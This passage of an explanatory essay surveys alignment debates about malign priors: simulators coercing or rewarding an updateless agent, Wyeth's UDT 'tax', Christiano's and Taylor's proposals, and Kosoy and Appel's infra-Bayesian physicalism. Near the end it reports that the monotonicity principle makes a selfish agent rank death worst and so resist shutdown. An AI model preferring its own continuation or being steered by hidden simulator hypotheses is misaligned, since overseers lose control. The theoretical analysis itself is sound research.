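This example returns to the choice between the hospital and the statue, with simulators who punish any copy of the agent that builds the hospital. It assumes arbitrary numbers throughout. The simulations have 999 times the weight of the original agent in Predictoria. The agent values a hospital in Predictoria at 1 and a punishment in a simulation at −1. The table multiplies each of the agent's payoffs by the weight of the world where it occurs. The simulators value a statue in Predictoria at 10, and they lose 1 by running the simulations and another 1 by carrying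 out punishments.

| | Simulators intervene | Simulators stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's policy is to obey | Agent 0, simulators 9 | Agent 1, simulators 0 |
| Agent's policy is to refuse | Agent −998, simulators −2 | Agent 1, simulators 0 |

An agent that takes the intervention as given builds the statue, because it gets 0 for building and −998 for refusing. An updateless agent compares policies, taking into account how the simulators would respond to each. If its policy is to obey, they intervene, because they get 9 instead of 0, and it loses the hospital. If its policy is to refuse, they stay out, because intervening would get them −2 instead of 0, and it keeps the hospital. The updateless agent therefore refuses, and it avoids the −998 as long as the simulators predict its policy correctly.

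An updateless agent has no reason to refuse a reward it considers large enough. Suppose the simulators give each copy a reward worth R for building the statue and don't punish anyone. Refusing still keeps them away and secures the hospital, worth 1, but obeying is now worth 999R. An agent that values the reward therefore obeys if R exceeds about a thousandth, the same threshold as for an agent that evaluates by intervention.

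However, the agent can hold out for more. If the simulators give up R to provide a reward of R, they would offer up to 9 for the statue. An agent that accepts any offer above a thousandth will get little more than a thousandth, while one that refuses anything below 5 will get 5 from simulators who predict this.

In the string model, conditioning lowered the amount the subagent had to offer, and an updateless policy also removes that advantage. A policy of outputting s applies in the ordinary worlds too, so its value under the prior is wR − (1 − w)c. When w is one in a billion, the subagent again has to offer 10.7 million.

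### A subagent that commits first

The game with punishments has two stable outcomes. If the simulators are certain to intervene, the agent does best to obey, and if the agent is certain to refuse, the simulators do best to stay out. Each side would like to convince the other that its own choice is fixed. The simulators might commit to punishing every copy that refuses, perhaps by building machines they can't switch off.

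The two sides are in different worlds, so neither commits before the other in the ordinary sense. The outcome depends on which side bases its decision on a prediction of the other's. Simulators who predict the agent's policy before committing find that it will refuse. They would lose 2 by committing and gain nothing, so they don't commit. Simulators who commit without predicting the policy are relying on the agent to examine their commitment and give in. If it refuses anyway, they lose 2 and the agent loses 998.

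An agent that made an exception for committed simulators would encourage simulators to commit. Anyone who wanted a statue could get one by making themselves unable to back down. The agent therefore also has to refuse simulators who committed because they expected commitment to work.

That leaves simulators that refusal can't discourage, because their behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy. They might be fanatics who punish hospital builders as a religious duty. Let f be their share of the simulators' weight. An agent that refuses gets 1 − 999f and an agent that obeys gets 0, so refusal is better only if f is below 1/999, which means the fanatics must have less weight than the original agent in Predictoria. If they make up 1 per cent of the simulators, the agent should obey, even though the other 99 per cent would have backed down. Harsher punishments make the condition stricter. If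 a punishment is worth −100 to the agent, the fanatics must have less than a hundredth of the original's weight.

### Whether corrupted beliefs can support a refusal

To choose this policy, an agent needs a model of its situation, and that model comes from a prior that may be malign. The reader of Wyeth's post who doubts that any decision theory can help adds that the agent can't justify acting independently of its beliefs by concluding that they are malign, because that conclusion would also be a belief.

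The commenter who proposed the policy replies with a sketch of a proof. Let O be the agent's observations, q the real world, and q_M a world where a malign agent M simulates those observations. The prior is malign if

p(q_M | O) > p(q | O).

M runs the simulation only if it expects to gain influence. Let L be the supposition that the agent decides without taking M's simulation into account. Under L, M expects no influence and doesn't run the simulation, so p(q_M | O, L) = 0 and the real world is more probable than the simulation.

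The policy can have this effect because it changes the output of M's program, even though the program's length stays the same. When M predicts a refusal, it doesn't simulate the agent, so its program no longer reproduces the agent's observations and drops out of the mixture. A probability of exactly zero is too optimistic, though, because fanatics and simulators who predict badly would run their simulations anyway.

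The critic doesn't see what L means, since an agent has to trust its own world model and can't set aside some of its forecasts at will. The defender calls L a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what would follow if the agent's decision procedure worked differently, and admits that nobody has formalised it. The critic then suggests a harder case that doesn't mention simulators. The agent can't look inside its world model, which suddenly starts to predict that most available actions will lower the agent's utility by 10 billion units.

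The critic seems to be right about this case. The agent can refuse M only if its beliefs represent M as a reasoner who would have acted differently if the agent's policy had been different. An agent with an opaque model has only the forecast, and if it ignored every forecast of disaster, it would also ignore the true ones. The people with the camera were in this position when they saw false pictures of an exploding machine. Even an agent that reasons explicitly about simulators has to use the same prior to estimate how many of them are fanatics.

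### The tax on an updateless agent

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) honours every commitment it would have wanted to make in advance. Wyeth argues in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) that such an agent may make deals its designers would regret, even if its beliefs are sound.

His example involves a perfect predictor, Omega, who flips a coin. On tails, Omega offers the agent $10. On heads, Omega pays the agent $1,000, but only if it would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the flip, a policy of refusing the $10 is worth $500 on average, and a policy of taking it is worth $5. An agent that expects the game would therefore commit in advance to refusing the money. A UDT agent refuses it without having made a commitment, even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. Wyeth's intuition is less clear about that case. He also asks what the agent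 should do if Omega demands $10 on tails, and then repeatedly demands another $10 because of the same flip.

Simulators could regain influence in the same way. In the earlier story, the original agent builds a statue, receives nothing, and learns that it is in Predictoria. The simulators could decide to reward only copies of an agent that would keep building statues after learning this, and they could test for it by simulating an agent that gets no reward for its first statue. An agent that updates will stop after one statue. A UDT agent still judges its policy by its starting weights, which give the simulators' world 999 times as much weight as Predictoria, so it keeps building statues as long as the rewards to its copies are large enough.

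Wyeth describes this as paying a tax to universes that the designers know are not their own. He concludes that UDT is malign "in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior". He would call it an alignment failure even if the agent became powerful enough to bear the tax easily. The agent's prior keeps influencing its decisions, so no amount of shared experience brings them into line with those of its designers. The difference would be harmless if the agent and its designers had nearly identical priors, but Wyeth doubts that there is an objective prior for them to share.

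He proposes letting agents learn before they make irreversible commitments, and having them keep updating at least until they know more than their designers. Until then, the designers could prevent them from modifying their own code, or build them to trust only the designers to modify it. He similarly advises people attracted to UDT to start from their present beliefs, not from a prior over all mathematical universes. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* expects advanced AI systems to develop in roughly this order anyway. The first ones would use common sense, as people do, and would formalise their decision theory only after thinking through problems like malign priors.

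However, an agent that keeps updating before it settles on a policy may learn about the simulators' commitments first, and then giving in looks best. Wyeth thinks it makes little sense for a young agent to think about a mathematical multiverse at all. An agent that never thinks about simulators gives them no reason to threaten it, but the Holy One started thinking about them unprompted while trying to explain her own position.

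### Using induction only to choose

A typical agent applies induction to its own experiences, treats the result as its beliefs, and acts on them. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano proposed the decision-theoretic agent mentioned with the string model, which uses induction only to learn how its decisions correlate with what it values. The definition of utility still includes something like the universal prior, which can determine how much each possible world counts, but that definition gives the agent's own experiences no special status.

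This is why, as Christiano told Kosoy, malign hypotheses can dominate an agent's expectations without dominating what it values. For example, if every simulation ends before the hospital opens, an agent that cares about patients builds the hospital even if it is probably in a simulation.

Christiano mentions two limits of this design. If the agent learns its values by induction from its experiences, for example by observing a human, simulators can attack the learning process. A malign hypothesis could predict everything the human has done so far and imply that the human really wants statues. The design also doesn't produce a reliable predictor, so people who want a forecast of tomorrow's camera footage need a different solution.

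For prediction, Jessica Taylor considers weighting by importance in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. She starts with a predictor that knows it is a physical device and considers what data such devices usually receive next. Aliens could build many such devices, feed them the data that humans have collected, and then send them their own message. They could do this without simulations by turning real planets into zoos and using nanobots to control what the devices there receive. Most devices that received the humans' data would then receive the aliens' message.

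Taylor's possible correction weights each device by how much of the universe depends on the decisions people make with it. If a million zoo Earths control one planet each, and the people of the natural Earth will settle ten billion planets, the natural Earth gets 10,000 times as much weight as all the zoos together.

The designers would have to choose the right measure of importance before the predictor had learned anything. If they measured importance by volume, the aliens could give each zoo a vast, useless region of space. Taylor compares this to trading acausally with aliens without yet knowing which resources they value. She is pessimistic about finding the right measure, and reports that Christiano was too.

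A commenter replies that nobody has to define importance by hand. An agent with the correct utility function will act as if it were on the natural Earth, because its decisions matter most there. But the commenter adds that this moves the problem to how the agent gets its utility function. If it infers the function by watching a teacher, aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort its values. Christiano's design has the same weakness.

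### Hypotheses without a pointer

Under all these proposals, a malign hypothesis keeps the advantage of being shorter. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to remove that advantage by eliminating the pointer, which they think probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, rather than a direct prediction of observations. The agent treats the outputs as uncertain because it can't run every program. One of these programs is the agent's own source code, G, which takes a history of actions and observations as input and returns the next action. The agent works out whether the world that a hypothesis describes runs G, and on which histories, instead of looking for its camera in that world.

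It does this with an operation that Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform. Roughly speaking, a world runs a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.3, so the probability that the world does not run the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same whatever the program's output, the overlap would be 1, and the lamp would provide no evidence that the world runs the program. This wouldn't prove that the world doesn't run it, because a closer look might reveal some detail of the lamp that depends on the program's output.

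Where an infra-Bayesian agent can't assign exact probabilities, it uses a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. A reply in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains why ordinary probabilities aren't enough. If an agent is certain what a program outputs, it can't meaningfully consider whether the world depends on that output, and the bridge transform counts more or less every program as running. To compare policies, an agent also has to leave its own future behaviour open.

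### How a physicalist agent compares policies

To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis to find which programs its world may be running. It then keeps only the possibilities in which G behaves as the policy prescribes. For each hypothesis, it calculates the expected loss in the worst remaining case, then averages these losses using the prior weights. It chooses the policy with the lowest average.

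The agent never updates the weights. Its observations matter only as inputs to the policy, which specifies an action for each possible history. Kosoy therefore describes the theory as a formal version of UDT, with some extra detail about what utility can depend on. If a world never runs G, every policy has the same loss there, so the hypothesis has no influence on the choice of policy. A world also typically has little influence if it contains so many copies of the agent that everything happens whatever the agent does.

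A plain UDT agent would also choose on behalf of copies that someone had given false memories. Kosoy and Appel think this would prevent learning, because an agent has to trust its memory to learn from it. Their agent takes responsibility for its action after a given history only if the world really ran G at each earlier step of that history. They hope to prove that this agent learns well, the kind of guarantee Wyeth wants from a theory of agents, but their paper doesn't include a proof.

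The theory also defines the agent's values in terms of computations. If the values referred to physical objects, each hypothesis would need a rule for recognising those objects in its own physics, and simulators could attack that rule as they attack the pointer. They could write a record of everything the agent cares about into some simple part of their world, where a short rule would be enough to locate it.

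### The effect on the bits

In the illustration of Christiano's camera scenario, the pointers made up 1,000 of the honest hypothesis's 1,100 bits and 600 of the civilisation's 730. A physicalist hypothesis doesn't need these pointers, so the honest hypothesis takes only 100 bits. The civilisation's hypothesis also no longer needs the 20 bits that selected the right data set, since a world that simulates a million agents runs G on this agent's history along with all the others. It therefore takes 110 bits, 10 more than the honest hypothesis, whereas before it took 370 fewer.

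Kosoy makes the same point to Christiano without numbers. Once the pointers are gone, a hypothesis has only the laws of physics left to explain, and she asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true one doesn't. Christiano agrees that simulators lose one advantage, but he thinks they keep another, because they can still concentrate on the worlds and decisions where they have most to gain. He therefore considers a decision-theoretic approach necessary. But he also says that any approach that evaluates policies by their consequences seems fine to him, and the physicalist agent does this, so he and Kosoy may disagree less than they appear to.

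Randomising the choice of prior could reduce the advantage that Christiano thinks remains. If people let historical accidents determine their universal machine, as Xu suggests in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a civilisation can't pick out the universes whose machines suit it. It would lose 20 to 30 bits, based on Xu's estimate of how rare those universes are. That would hardly matter to a civilisation with a lead of 370 bits, but it could eliminate a lead of 10 bits.

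Xu points out that the method fails if the history is easy to simulate, as it may be in some universes, or if civilisations coordinate. For example, a billion civilisations, each suited to a different machine, could agree to write the same message on behalf of their shared interests. Whichever machine people ended up with would give a large weight to one of them, and that one would deliver the message.

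### Within thirty bits

Kosoy and Appel say that malign hypotheses involving simulators remain possible for a physicalist agent, but no longer overwhelmingly outweigh the true hypothesis. They say this should make it feasible to defend the agent by requiring some consensus among hypotheses. For example, a designer could have the agent act only if the action is safe under every hypothesis with more than a billionth of the weight.

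Christiano replies that a threshold can't help once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability. For it to help, the description of the benign hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than theirs, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. The 30-bit figure is his judgement of how low a threshold can usefully go, but a much lower one would clearly cause trouble. If the benign hypothesis is 370 bits longer than the leading one, as in the original camera illustration, a threshold low enough to include it also includes every other hypothesis of that length or shorter that fits the data. Some of these would predict disaster after any action, so the agent would never act.

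Christiano doubts that removing the pointer is enough to make the honest hypothesis competitive. The honest hypothesis has the advantage under the illustrative figures, but nobody has calculated the real lengths.

The commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* also divides the defence into improving the weights and acting cautiously on them. The designers would improve the weights by letting hypotheses refer to the agent's source code using few bits, so that "the place where this code runs" would be a short pointer to the real agent.

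To act cautiously, the agent would concentrate on periods about which its hypotheses agree. Suppose it is learning what a teacher wants, and the honest and malign hypotheses make the same predictions about the teacher until next March. The agent gives little weight to anything later and pursues what the teacher seems to be trying to achieve before then. When March comes, it observes the teacher, the malign hypotheses lose weight, and it can look further ahead. This resembles "knows what it knows" learning, in which a predictor declines to answer when it is uncertain. A reply calls the approach decent if people are satisfied with an agent that learns only intermediate goals. But simulators would most like to influence decisions with irreversible effects after March, and the method gives those effects the least weight.

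### When being copied is a reward

The bridge transform can show that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, so Kosoy and Appel require that an agent's loss never increase when the world runs more programs. They call this the monotonicity principle. A reply in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* illustrates it with an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. A world that runs the agent in neither room must be the worst for it, and a world that runs it in both must be the best, however unpleasant the rooms are. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy never increases its loss. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

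The principle would also change the refusal game. If the simulators stay out, their world doesn't run the agent, and for a selfish agent nothing that happens there could be worse, not even being copied and punished. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer being left alone. But the simulators can now reward it just by running its program. An agent that refuses them gives up its existence in their world, and if that world has 999 times the weight of Predictoria, this could easily matter more to it than a hospital.

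Kosoy and Appel find the monotonicity principle odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. They also consider accepting the consequences. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still regarded monotonicity as the strongest objection to the theory. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions. Without that requirement, an agent can consider a punished copy worse than no copy, so the simulators' threats can work on it again unless it has a policy of refusing them.

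### Whether designers can choose the hypotheses

All of this assumes that designers can decide what form an agent's hypotheses take. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubts that they could control a machine's thinking so precisely. The commenter argues that the human genome doesn't seem to contain a particular rule for connecting physics with experience, and that people who have such rules learn them. The commenter would rather train an AI to dislike revising its whole picture of reality because of arguments about observers, and to ask for help when it is tempted to. Kosoy answers that programmers write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so they control which ones the agent can use. She can imagine training against such revisions, but says it wouldn't be trivial.

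Kosoy also suspects that an agent with ordinary hypotheses could learn to reason as a physicalist. One of its hypotheses would have to be a physicalist agent, with a goal such as maximising its own weight in the mixture. This might protect the outer agent from simulators, but she worries that it could be "out of the frying pan and into the fire", because the protector would be another subagent with its own goals.
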